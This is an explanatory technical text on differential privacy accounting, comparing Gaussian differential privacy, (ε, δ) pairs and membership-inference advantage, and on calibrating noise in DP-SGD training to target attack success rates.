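Gomez and colleagues argue that machine-learning papers should report μ instead of ε at a fixed δ. They want a measure with one or two parameters, one of which works as a privacy budget and is enough on its own to compare mechanisms. The measure should also describe commonly used mechanisms with little loss of accuracy.

A full trade-off function or privacy profile is accurate but not concise. A pair (ε, δ) is concise but fails on ordering and accuracy. Gomez and colleagues also consider zero-concentrated differential privacy, a one-parameter guarantee that limits the Rényi divergences, a family of averages of the ratio between the two output probabilities. They reject it because converting these averages into error rates always loses information. A result in Su's review illustrates why this loss matters for the advantage. Every Rényi divergence of order above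 1 is larger for Gaussian noise with μ = 1 than for the receptionist's randomised response with ε = 1, yet the attacker's advantage is smaller against the Gaussian noise (0.383 versus 0.462).

The procedure starts with an accountant, a program that computes the trade-off function of a complicated mechanism numerically. The analyst then looks for the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies on or below the computed one everywhere. The computed curve consists of straight segments, so it is enough to check the corners. Each corner (α, β) requires a μ of at least

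Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

and the largest of these values is the answer. Because the Gaussian curve never lies above the true one, the resulting μ is a valid guarantee even if the fit is poor.

Gomez and colleagues measure the fit by the *regret*, which is how far one must shift the exact curve down and to the left until no part of it is above the reported curve. They regard μ as an essentially complete description if the regret is below 10⁻². They prove that the advantages calculated from the two curves differ by at most twice the regret, so below this threshold μ overstates the advantage by at most two percentage points.

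Their main test case is DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training. It limits the influence of each record on every update and adds Gaussian noise. They took the settings of an image classifier that De and colleagues had trained in 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Training took 2,000 steps with σ = 9.4 and used about a third of the images at each step. The mechanism is 1.57-GDP with a regret of about 0.001. According to the Gaussian formula its advantage is therefore about 0.57, whereas the quoted pair allows 0.999. At a false-positive rate of 10%, an attacker can catch at most 61% of members, while a reader of the pair would have to allow for more than 99.9%. (A comparison table in the same paper gives μ = 1.3 for this run. That would put the figure at 51%, so 1.57 is the value consistent with the rest of the paper.)

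For the same run, the regret of reporting the pair is 0.217. This is about half the difference between the two advantages, as expected if the error is greatest near the balanced test. Gomez and colleagues also note that μ fits DP-SGD better than ε fits the Laplace mechanism, where the regret is 0.034, even though ε is generally accepted as a description of Laplace noise.

The fit improves with more noise and more steps, but it does not consistently improve or worsen as the fraction of records in each step grows. As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues suggest that the regret will be below 0.01 if σ is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. This holds for the version of DP-SGD that includes each record in each batch independently at random. Many implementations shuffle the data instead but report the guarantee for independent sampling, which can considerably overstate their privacy.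 This problem remains whether they report μ or ε.

Outside machine learning, Gomez and colleagues looked at TopDown, the algorithm the US Census Bureau used to protect the 2020 census. It is 2.702-GDP, and the Gaussian curve again follows the exact trade-off curve closely. Their calculation takes a few seconds on a laptop, whereas an earlier analysis with purpose-built code took more than nine hours on 96 processors.

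### When the fit is poor

Some mechanisms have no finite μ. One example is the clinic's original count, whose noise never exceeded 2. Its trade-off function starts at a height of 0.9 because the number 43 reveals Maria's membership. Every Gaussian curve starts at 1, so none lies entirely below that function. An analyst who knows only one (ε, δ) pair with δ above 0 cannot guarantee a finite μ either, because the pair might belong to a mechanism of this kind.

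A pure ε guarantee, with δ = 0, does imply a finite μ. Gomez and colleagues find it by matching the advantage against randomised response, which gives

μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1))

For ε = 1, μ is 1.23. The trade-off function of randomised response consists of two straight lines, and a Gaussian curve through the same ends and corner lies below both, so the Gaussian guarantee is valid but very pessimistic away from the corner. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker can catch at most 2.7% of members under randomised response, whereas the Gaussian guarantee with μ = 1.23 allows 13.7%. In Gomez and colleagues' example of randomised response, the regret is 0.058, well over their threshold.

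For other mechanisms, the trade-off function is not known. Report-noisy-max, which publishes only the name of the option with the highest noisy score, has no known general formula for its trade-off function. Methods that adapt the noise to the data usually come with only a pure or approximate guarantee. In all these cases, Gomez and colleagues advise publishing the usual ε at a fixed δ together with the tightest description available, such as a table of the privacy profile, the trade-off function or the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy.

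### How large a μ is acceptable

Organisations have guidelines for ε and almost none for μ. In a follow-up note, *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Kulynych and Honkela (2026) look for the μ that carries the same risk as a given pure ε. The answer depends heavily on the measure of risk. They compare the two guarantees by the ratio TPR/FPR, which pure ε limits to e^ε. For ε = 1, the Gaussian mechanism reaches this limit with μ = 0.40 at a false-positive rate of 1%, and with μ = 0.23 at a rate of 10⁻⁵. Kulynych and Honkela recommend dividing ε by 5 as a cautious general rule, or by 3 where low-probability events don't matter.

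Matching the advantage instead gives μ = 1.23, as in the previous conversion, which is about six times Kulynych and Honkela's cautious figure of 0.2. A Gaussian mechanism with μ = 0.2 has an advantage of 0.080, against 0.462 for randomised response at ε = 1. They chose the ratio over the difference because they consider it more robust at low false-positive rates. Setting μ by the advantage alone therefore adds much less noise than they recommend.

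### Objections

Most published objections to reporting μ are ones that Gomez and colleagues say they have encountered themselves. One is that Gaussian differential privacy is only an approximation for mechanisms with very many steps. Dong and colleagues proved that the combined trade-off function of many small releases approaches a Gaussian curve. Other researchers used this limit to derive a simple formula for DP-SGD, but Gopi and co-authors later showed that the formula understated the privacy loss. Gomez and colleagues answer that their μ comes from the exact curve for the actual number of steps and always errs towards overstating the risk, which seems to answer the objection completely.

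The other objection is that μ together with its regret is just another two-parameter guarantee. They reply that δ and regret play different roles, because a reader needs δ to interpret ε, while μ is a valid bound whatever the regret is. They conclude that values of μ are comparable across any mechanisms and settings. This goes a little too far, because μ is only a bound, and a loose bound can put two mechanisms in the wrong order. Randomised response at ε = 1 has μ = 1.23, so a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1.2 looks slightly more private. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker can identify 13% of members against the Gaussian mechanism, compared with 2.7% against randomised response. The regret is optional in their procedure, but it is worth calculating when comparing different kinds of mechanism.

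Their threshold is also less suitable for attacks with low false-positive rates. An error of one percentage point is small relative to an advantage of 0.57. But at μ = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best attacker catches only 1.8% of members, so the same error would be more than half of that 1.8%. Gomez and colleagues checked this region by plotting their fits on logarithmic scales and found that the curves stayed close for the mechanisms they tested.

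### From an advantage back to μ

If a reader knows that a mechanism is Gaussian, the advantage η is as good as μ, because the formula can be inverted:

μ = 2Φ⁻¹((1 + η)/2)

An advantage of 0.383 gives μ = 1, which determines the rest of the trade-off curve. For example, an attacker can identify 9.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Gaussian curves with different values of μ meet only at the two corners, so any other point on a curve is enough to determine μ.

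Without that knowledge, an advantage determines only the tangent line with slope −1, which meets both axes at 1 − η. Many curves touch this line, at different places and with different shapes on either side. The clinic's bounded noise had an advantage of 0.4, which the inverse formula would convert to μ = 1.05, but that mechanism has no finite μ.

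## Three mechanisms with the same advantage and different risks

Suppose the clinic is choosing between three mechanisms that all have an advantage of 0.383. In the first, the receptionist says whether Maria is a patient, using randomised response with ε = 0.807, so she tells the truth 69.1% of the time. In the second, the clinic publishes its count of patients over sixty with Gaussian noise and μ = 1. In the third, the clinic goes through its list of patients and publishes each full record, without noise, with probability 0.383.

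### The clear-text mechanism

Researchers call the last mechanism "name-and-shame". *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (2023) describes its usual form, which publishes one randomly chosen record without protection. People use it to illustrate which values of δ are small enough to give meaningful privacy, and nobody proposes it as a serious algorithm. If the clinic has 1,000 patients, the usual form has an advantage of only 0.001, although every release completely exposes one patient. The version with an advantage of 0.383 would expose about 383 of the 1,000.

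The clinic publishes each patient's record with probability λ. Maria's record appears with probability λ if she is a patient and never appears if she is not. The attacker learns nothing about her from other people's records, because the clinic decides on each one separately.

An attacker who sees Maria's record answers "member" and can't be wrong. If he doesn't see it, he can only guess. A non-member's record is always missing, so to reach a false-positive rate of α he must answer "member" in a fraction α of the releases where he sees nothing. He then misses Maria only if the clinic withholds her record, which has probability 1 − λ, and his guess is also "not a member", which has probability 1 − α. The trade-off function is therefore

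f(α) = (1 − λ)(1 − α)

The gap between this line and the perfect-privacy line 1 − α is λ(1 − α). It is largest at α = 0, so the advantage is λ, and the attacker achieves it with no false positives.

### What the attacker gets from each

The table gives the largest share of members an attacker can identify at several false-positive rates. The last column gives the limit for any mechanism with an advantage of 0.383.

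| False-positive rate | Randomised response, ε = 0.807 | Gaussian noise, μ = 1 | Clear text, λ = 0.383 | Limit from the advantage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 9.2% | 38.9% | 39.3% |
| 10% | 22.4% | 38.9% | 44.5% | 48.3% |
| 30.9% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 57.3% | 69.1% |

An attacker who runs 1,000 tests on patients and 1,000 on non-patients, and tolerates one false accusation, correctly identifies about 2 patients under randomised response, 18 under Gaussian noise and 384 under the clear-text mechanism. If a fair coin decides membership and he aims only to be right as often as possible, he is right 69.1% of the time against all three.

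The mechanisms differ in how they spread the evidence over their outputs. Under randomised response, every answer is equally weak evidence. A "yes" is 2.24 times as likely if Maria is a patient as if she is not, so an attacker who starts from even odds can never be more than 69.1% sure that she is one. He can reduce his false positives only by ignoring some "yes" answers at random, which reduces his true positives in the same proportion.

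With Gaussian noise, only a few of the published counts reveal much about whether Maria is a patient. When the data include her, an attacker who starts from even odds becomes at least 90% sure that she is a patient in 4.5% of releases. The clear-text mechanism makes him certain in 38.3% of releases. In the rest, her record is not published, and he considers it 62% likely that she is not a patient.

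### What the advantage guarantees by itself

By definition, the TPR minus the FPR is at most λ, so

TPR ≤ α + λ

This limit can't be tightened without knowing more about the mechanism, because some mechanisms reach it. Suppose a mechanism reveals with probability λ whether someone is a member, and otherwise reveals nothing. An attacker who answers "member" whenever it reveals membership, and some of the time when it reveals nothing, has a true-positive rate of α + λ at every false-positive rate α up to 1 − λ. The clear-text mechanism reveals slightly less, because it never proves that someone is absent, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the two true-positive rates are almost identical.

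For the same reason, knowing that a mechanism has advantage λ does not establish an (ε, δ) guarantee for any δ below λ. Under the clear-text mechanism, Maria's record appears with probability λ if she is in the data and never if she is not, so δ must be at least λ however large ε is, as with the number 43 in the clinic's bounded noise. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) describes a (0, δ) mechanism as one that is completely vulnerable, but only with probability δ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, randomised response has ε = 0.807 and the Gaussian mechanism has ε = 4.38, while the clear-text mechanism has no finite ε.

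Capping the advantage at a very small value, such as the 10⁻⁵ that is usual for δ, would limit clear-text publication of each person's data to one release in 100,000. It would also make Gaussian noise useless, because σ would have to be about 40,000 times the sensitivity.

### The argument for low false-positive rates

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should stop judging attacks by accuracy. Accuracy counts false positives and missed members equally, but attackers rarely do. For example, someone extracting training data from a model generates many candidates and then uses a membership test to pick out the real ones. Missing a few does little harm, but false positives fill the list with candidates that weren't in the training data. In a sensitive medical dataset, reliably identifying even a few people is a breach.

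Carlini and colleagues' main example is the simple attack proposed by Yeom and colleagues, which classifies a record as a member if the model's loss on it, a measure of the model's error, is low. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and tested the attack on those and 25,000 others. Its accuracy was 60%, an advantage of 0.2. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right to classify them as non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members.

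This attack is good at proving that a person was not in the dataset, which usually harms no one. If it were instead equally good at proving that a person was in the dataset, it would have the same accuracy but be far more dangerous.

Another objection to accuracy is that it averages over people. Suppose one attack is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time on each user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first completely exposes a few people and the second is practically useless. This objection does not apply to the advantage as defined here, which is the worst case over records. The first attack has an advantage of 1 on any user in the exposed 0.1%, so the mechanism's advantage is also 1.

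The objection about how errors are weighted does apply here, as the three mechanisms show, because the advantage is still an average over the mechanism's outputs. It averages a release that exposes Maria with one that reveals nothing about her. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues show the contrast with two guessing games. In the game for the advantage, the attacker chooses the two inputs that are easiest to tell apart and then receives a random output. In the game for pure differential privacy, the attacker also chooses the output, so even a very rare output counts in full.

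Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic scales and reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Their attack, LiRA, trains many models with and without the target record, fits a normal distribution to the losses in each case, and compares how likely the target model's loss is under each distribution. At low false-positive rates, it identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

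The recommendation has become common practice. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) reports results at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the benchmark *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% as the primary standard for privacy audits. The choice of rate matters because the best attacker against the Gaussian mechanism identifies about five times as many members at 1% as at 0.1%.

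### When accuracy is the right question

Measuring a test only at a single low false-positive rate overlooks people who care more about missing members than about false alarms. Chen and colleagues give the example of a copyright owner who wants to find every one of her works that a model may have been trained on. She can check false alarms by hand, but she won't find a work that the test misses. For this case, they measure the share of non-members that a test can correctly rule out while missing only 0.1% of members. By this measure, the clear-text mechanism leaks the least of the three. The best test can rule out 0.16% of non-members, compared with 0.22% for randomised response and 1.8% for Gaussian noise.

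Chen and colleagues keep accuracy as the measure when both kinds of error are about equally serious. The advantage then determines how often the best attacker would be right about a record if membership were a coin toss. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues defend the advantage on these grounds, arguing that people can relate to an attacker's success rate more easily than to ε. They work with 1 minus the advantage, which they call Bayes security.

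Whatever the prior odds of membership, the attacker's error rate is provably at least (1 − advantage) times what it would be without seeing the output. If he starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that Maria is a patient, he can answer "not a member" and be wrong 10% of the time. Seeing the output of a mechanism with an advantage of 0.383 can lower his error rate to no less than 6.2%, and the clear-text mechanism reaches that minimum.

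One example from Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, however, works better as a warning. In randomised response with a million possible answers, a person reports the true value with slightly raised probability and otherwise a random other value. At ε = 10, an attacker trying to decide between two values is right only 51.1% of the time, and they take this as reassurance that the mechanism is safer than its ε suggests.

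2.2% of people report their true value, and someone with that value is about 22,000 times as likely to report it as someone with the other candidate value. This mechanism is very nearly the clear-text mechanism with λ = 0.022. Whether it is safe depends on whether one worries about the average person or about the 2.2%, and that choice can't be made from the advantage.

### Training error and error on new data

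The advantage also limits overfitting, meaning the extent to which a model does better on its training data than on new data. Yeom and colleagues prove this with an attack that needs nothing but the model's loss on the record in question. If the loss can never exceed some value B, the attacker answers "not a member" with probability loss/B. He does this more often for new records, because the model's loss on them tends to be higher. His advantage works out as

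(average loss on new data − average loss on training data) / B

No attacker can do better than the mechanism's advantage, so the gap between the two losses is at most B times the advantage. For a classifier that scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, B is 1. An advantage of 0.01 therefore means that the error rate on new data is, on average over training sets, at most one percentage point above the error rate on the training data. (The comparison swaps one record for another, so this is the advantage under the replace-one convention. The add-remove advantage can be half as large.)

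The image classifier of Carlini and colleagues classified all of its training images correctly, but only 92% of new images. For a classifier, the attack amounts to answering "member" whenever the model gets the image right. This catches every member and falsely accuses 92% of non-members, for an advantage of 0.08. The attack is worthless for exposing people, but the developer can use its advantage as an exact measure of how much the model overfits. The shape of the trade-off function doesn't matter for measuring overfitting, so the three mechanisms with an advantage of 0.383 give the same guarantee for this purpose.

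The relationship holds in only one direction. Yeom and colleagues construct a training algorithm whose models barely overfit but still reveal which records they were trained on. The algorithm uses secret keys to turn each training record into a few strange-looking inputs, and it trains the model to give a particular answer to each. An accomplice who knows the keys can then check whether any record was in the training data by querying the model on the inputs derived from that record.

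With ten possible answers and three keys, a non-member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so its error on new data can't be used to detect the leak. Yeom and colleagues trained image classifiers in a similar way, and the classifiers lost very little accuracy.

### A hundred runs

Organisations usually publish more than once, and an advantage that looks harmless for one release can correspond to very different risks after many. Suppose the clinic runs a mechanism 100 times, with fresh randomness each time, and each run has an advantage of 0.01.

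With Gaussian noise, an advantage of 0.01 corresponds to μ = 0.025. The attacker averages the 100 outputs, which raises μ tenfold to 0.25, and his advantage becomes 0.0997. With randomised response, ε is 0.02 per run. He follows the majority of the 100 answers, for an advantage of 0.080. With the clear-text mechanism he needs Maria's record to appear only once, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634

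Noisy evidence accumulates slowly because much of it is misleading and cancels out. Over k runs, the evidence grows about k-fold and its random scatter grows by a factor of √k, so the attacker's advantage grows roughly as √k while it is small. Clear text is never misleading, so nothing cancels and the advantage grows almost in proportion to k at first.

When only a mechanism's advantage is known, the clear-text figure is the one to plan for, because it is the worst case for repeated use.

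Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give an example in which the same effect appears within a single mechanism. It takes one of four secrets as input and gives one of three symbols as output, with these probabilities:

| Secret | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 | Symbol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

After one run, an attacker has an advantage of 0.4 in telling A from C and the same advantage in telling B from D. After two runs, the advantage is 0.56 for A and C and 0.64 for B and D. Symbol 3 can come only from D, so it identifies D as a published name would. An auditor who chose A and C as the most exposed pair after one run, and then tested only that pair after two, would understate the worst case.

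To limit the advantage after many runs, we therefore have to track another quantity across the runs and convert it to an advantage at the end. For Gaussian noise, this can be μ. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) use the chi-square divergence in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, where they set the noise in private training by the highest attack accuracy they will accept. The chi-square divergence is the variance, when the record is absent, of the ratio between an output's probabilities with and without the record.

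For independent runs, one plus the total divergence is the product of (one plus the divergence) over the runs. The advantage is at most half the square root of the total divergence. For the 100 Gaussian runs, this bound is 0.127, about a quarter more than the true advantage of 0.0997.

### Adding a bound on epsilon

Ghazi and Issa, who recommend tracking ε and the advantage together, work out the worst mechanism that satisfies a limit on each. It is easy to describe in the receptionist's terms. On most calls she says nothing, and on the rest she uses randomised response with the largest ε allowed. For δ = 0 and an advantage of η, the fraction of calls that she answers is

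η · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With η = 0.01 and ε = 1, she answers 2.2% of calls and tells the truth on 73% of those. Without a limit on ε, she would answer 1% of calls and always tell the truth, so the exposure would be the same as under the clear-text mechanism.

The table shows the largest possible advantage after 100 runs. The middle column uses only the ε of each run, and the last column also uses the limit of 0.01 on each run's advantage.

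| ε per run | Limit from ε alone | Limit from ε and an advantage of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 1 | above 0.999 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.63 |

At ε = 0.1, each limit alone allows at least twice the advantage that both allow together. The ε bound limits how much evidence any one output can give, and the advantage bound limits how often informative outputs appear. At ε = 0.02 the advantage bound adds nothing, because a mechanism with that ε can't have an advantage above 0.01.

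Ghazi and Issa also prove a limit for many runs with small ε. The combined trade-off function approaches a Gaussian curve whose μ satisfies

μ²/2 = the sum of ε · η over all the runs

For 100 runs with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the sum is 0.1, so μ is 0.447 and the advantage is 0.177, very close to the exact figure. The formula also shows when tracking η is useful. A mechanism with small ε has an advantage of at most about ε/2, and tracking η helps when the advantage is well below that limit. The advantage of Laplace noise with small ε is close to ε/2, so tracking η helps very little.

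For mechanisms that use a random sample of the data, knowing the advantage as well as ε gives a tighter bound over repeated runs. If a mechanism looks at a random 1% of the records, its advantage falls to 1% of what it was, while its ε falls by slightly less. With this sampling, randomised response at ε = 1 has ε = 0.017 and an advantage of 0.0046, about half the maximum for that ε. After 100 such runs, the upper bound on the advantage is about 0.05 using both numbers and 0.07 using ε alone.

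The method can use more than one ε and one advantage. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* solves the case of two (ε, δ) pairs that hold at once. If the pair with the larger ε has a δ of 0, the worst mechanism chooses at random between two probabilities of answering truthfully, whereas Ghazi and Issa's worst mechanism either answers with one fixed probability of truth or reveals nothing. If that δ is above 0, the mechanism also reveals the truth with certainty in a fraction δ of its runs. In an example with the pairs (0.3, 0) and (0.15, 0.02), Ghazi and Issa's limit is close to the exact one after 3 runs but much too loose after 20. Each further pair brings the description closer to the full trade-off function, which is the only description that stays exact when mechanisms run repeatedly.

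## DP-SGD with noise chosen to meet a target advantage

DP-SGD runs a noisy mechanism thousands of times. Each step selects a batch of records and computes each record's gradient, the change to the model that would fit that record better. It then shortens any gradient longer than a fixed clipping limit and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients. The *noise multiplier* σ is the standard deviation of this noise divided by the clipping limit. Developers usually choose σ to meet a target ε at a small δ. They can instead choose it to meet a target advantage, which requires far less noise but protects less well against attackers who want few false positives.

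### Adding up the evidence

Suppose each batch includes a given record with probability p, independently of the other records. An attacker who knows everything else can subtract the other gradients from each noisy sum, which in the worst case leaves one number per step. If the record is not in the training data, this number follows a standard normal distribution. If it is, the distribution is shifted up by 1/σ with probability p and unchanged otherwise.

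Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that no attack on the trained model has a larger advantage than the best attack on this list of numbers. Because each training step depends on the steps before it, they replace the real steps with worst-case ones, one at a time, and show that no replacement reduces the total variation distance.

The two distributions of the list are an example of a *dominating pair*. A pair P (record absent) and Q (record present) dominates a mechanism if, at every ε, the smallest δ that holds for the pair is at least as large as the smallest δ that holds for the mechanism. Any limit on attacks against the pair therefore also applies to attacks against the mechanism, so the analyst no longer needs to consider datasets or gradients.

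The *privacy loss* of an output o is ln(Q(o)/P(o)). It is positive if the output is more likely with the record and negative if it is more likely without it. Write Y for the loss when the record is present and X for the loss when it is absent. The attacker's best balanced test answers "member" whenever the loss is above 0, so its TPR is Pr[Y > 0] and its FPR is Pr[X > 0]. This gives the bound that Kulynych and colleagues use in their 2024 paper on noise calibration:

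advantage ≤ Pr[Y > 0] − Pr[X > 0]

The loss is useful because the losses of independent runs add up. The clinic's original count, with noise between −2 and +2, is simple enough to work through by hand:

| Privacy loss | Probability if Maria is a patient (Y) | Probability if she is not (X) |
|---|---|---|
| +∞ (the number 43) | 0.1 | 0 |
| ln 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| −ln 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| −∞ (the number 38) | 0 | 0.1 |

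For one release, the bound is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the advantage found earlier. For two releases with fresh noise, the attacker adds two independent losses. The sum is above 0 with probability 0.55 if Maria is a patient and 0.09 if she is not, so his advantage is 0.55 − 0.09 = 0.46.

A privacy accountant can compute the advantage over thousands of steps. It places the privacy losses on a fine grid, rounding in the attacker's favour, and combines the steps with a fast Fourier transform. The analyst calculates the advantage only after all the steps are combined. Any accountant that reports δ for a chosen ε also works, because the advantage is δ at ε = 0.

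In one DP-SGD setting with ε = 4, Mahloujifar and colleagues analysed the training directly and found a membership inference advantage of at most about 0.36, whereas converting ε to a bound on advantage gave about 0.97.

### Searching for the smallest noise

Kulynych and colleagues gave the first full treatment of choosing noise to meet a target advantage. More noise never helps the attacker, so a binary search finds the smallest σ at which the computed advantage meets the target. The same kind of search for a target TPR takes about a minute on an ordinary computer for a training run of 10,000 steps.

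Developers usually choose σ indirectly, through ε. They fix δ, solve the tight bound from ε and δ for the ε that guarantees the target advantage, and then search for the σ that meets this ε. Going through ε can add much more noise than the target requires. For the clinic's Gaussian count, a target advantage of 0.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ requires ε = 0.20 under the bound, and therefore a standard deviation of about 16. The true advantage at that standard deviation is only about 0.025, and the exact formula for Gaussian noise shows that a standard deviation of 4.0 is enough for 0.1.

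Kulynych and colleagues simulated a DP-SGD run of 10,000 steps in which each batch included each record with probability 0.001. They set δ to 10⁻⁵ and tried target advantages from 0.01 to 0.25. Searching directly for noise that met the target advantage required up to 3.5 times less noise than first converting the target to ε.

### What less noise gives up

A target advantage leaves the attacker's success at low false-positive rates almost unrestricted, as the clear-text mechanism showed. The usual route is wasteful, but it does limit that success. Kulynych and colleagues calculate how much protection a developer could lose by switching. For a target advantage η and a false-positive rate α below (1 − η)/2, there is a mechanism for which the attacker's TPR rises by at least

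η − δ − 2αη/(1 − η)

The mechanism is the four-output one of Kairouz and colleagues, in which the receptionist sometimes reveals the truth for certain and otherwise uses randomised response. For a target advantage of 0.5, the usual route requires e^ε to be 3, so at a false-positive rate of 10% the attacker catches at most 30% of members. If the only requirement is an advantage of 0.5, the receptionist may reveal the truth half of the time and nothing otherwise, and the attacker then catches 60%. The difference is 30 percentage points, and it rises to 48 at a false-positive rate of 1%.

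Kulynych and colleagues say that this overstates the increase for Gaussian noise, but whether it does depends on the baseline. A single Gaussian release with an advantage of 0.5 lets the attacker catch 53% of members at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is 23 points above the 30% that ε and δ permit. The usual route, however, would have produced a Gaussian release with σ = 3.4 instead of 0.74. Against that release the attacker catches only 16%, so the increase is 37 points. Most of that increase is the loss of protection that the developer never asked for, since the noisier release has an advantage of about 0.12, far below the target.

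### Fixing the true-positive rate instead

Kulynych and colleagues recommend a different target, the TPR at a chosen false-positive rate α. The developer sets the largest acceptable TPR at α and searches for the smallest noise that keeps the TPR within that limit. The limit also holds at every lower false-positive rate, because an attacker can't correctly identify more members by labeling fewer records as members. The calculation needs the trade-off function, not just the probabilities that X and Y exceed 0, but the accountant already has the information to compute it.

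For a single Gaussian release there is again a formula. If β is the smallest acceptable false-negative rate, then

σ = sensitivity / (Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β))

To keep an attacker from identifying more than 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, a clinic needs to add noise with a standard deviation of 1.47 to its count. The attacker's membership inference advantage is then 0.27.

The noise reduction is smaller than with a target advantage but still large enough to matter in training. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the sentiment of sentences from the SST-2 dataset. They used five noise levels, with ε from 1.45 to 3.95 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For each model, they calculated the attacker's highest possible true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, both from the single (ε, δ) pair and from the full trade-off function.

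At the same limit on the TPR, the exact calculation allowed a model up to 18.3 percentage points more accurate. The gain comes entirely from the calculation, which permits less noise at the same risk. Each noise level had only one training run, so part of the 18.3 points could be chance, although the direction of the gain agrees with the simulations and with a second experiment on images.

The method leaves two problems open. First, it doesn't settle which numbers to use as targets. Kulynych and colleagues ask whether a false-positive rate of 5%, a convention from scientific testing, is compatible with data protection law, but they don't answer. Second, a mechanism that sometimes publishes records can still meet a target set at a single point on the trade-off curve. A clinic that published each patient's record with probability 0.04 would pass the test above, because an attacker would catch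 4.96% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Kulynych and colleagues advise using ε with a very small δ for mechanisms of this kind. DP-SGD isn't one of them, because its noise is Gaussian.

They still see a use for a target advantage where the aim is to limit overfitting.

### A formula for training that uses each record once per epoch

Most analyses of DP-SGD assume that records join batches independently, but real training loops usually use each record once per epoch. In *random allocation*, each epoch assigns every record to one of M steps, uniformly and independently of the other records. In October 2026, Ertan and van Dijk published an upper bound on the accuracy of any attack on a model trained this way. The bound depends only on M, the number of epochs E and σ.

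In one epoch, the worst case for the record is again a list of numbers, one per step. Without the record, the M numbers are independent standard normal values. With it, one of them, at a random step, is shifted up by 1/σ. The probability of a given list x₁, …, x_M with the record, divided by its probability without the record, is the average of the M terms

e^(x_j/σ − 1/(2σ²))

When the record is absent, each term has a mean of 1 and a variance of e^(1/σ²) − 1. The terms are independent, so the variance of their average is M times smaller:

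χ² = (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M

This variance is the chi-square divergence for one epoch. The allocation is redrawn every epoch, so the divergences combine as they do over independent runs. The total is

c = (1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1

The advantage is half the average distance of the probability ratio from 1. The average distance of any quantity from its mean is at most its standard deviation, so the advantage is at most ½√c. The matching limit on accuracy, if membership is a coin toss, is

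accuracy ≤ ½ + ¼ · √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1)

For example, if training runs for 10 epochs of 100 steps with σ = 1.737, then 1/σ² is 0.3314 and e^(1/σ²) − 1 is 0.393. Dividing by 100 gives 0.00393, and 1.00393 to the power of 10 is 1.040. So c is 0.040, its square root is 0.20, and the accuracy is at most 0.55, which means the advantage is at most 0.10.

A developer can also solve the formula for σ. For a target advantage λ of at most one half,

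σ = 1/√(ln(1 + M · ((1 + 4λ²)^(1/E) − 1)))

A computer evaluates this in about a microsecond. When c is small, c is roughly E(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M, so at a fixed σ the limit on the advantage grows with the square root of the number of epochs and shrinks with the square root of the number of steps per epoch.

### The exact value and the cost of the formula

Ertan and van Dijk also calculate the advantage against the worst-case lists exactly, by numerical integration. In the example, the best possible accuracy is 0.539 and the advantage is 0.079, compared with 0.55 and 0.10 from the formula. The formula overestimates both because it uses only the variance of the probability ratio. The ratio's distribution is close to bell-shaped here, and for a bell-shaped distribution the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 of the standard deviation. With σ fixed and many more steps than epochs, the formula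 overstates the advantage by a factor approaching √(π/2), or about 1.25.

A developer who uses the exact calculation can therefore add less noise. For an advantage of 0.10 in the example, σ can be 1.426 instead of 1.737. Across nine combinations of 100, 250 or 500 steps and 10, 20 or 40 epochs, the formula required 14.9% to 25.3% more noise than the exact method. Finding the exact σ took about ten seconds, and proving that it met the target took between one and eleven minutes. No accountant that uses only M, E and σ can certify less noise, because there is a training run whose final model reveals exactly the worst-case lists.

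At this σ, ε is between 0.94 and 1.02 for δ = 10⁻⁵. The upper bound on the advantage computed from ε and δ alone is 0.44 to 0.47, more than four times the true value.

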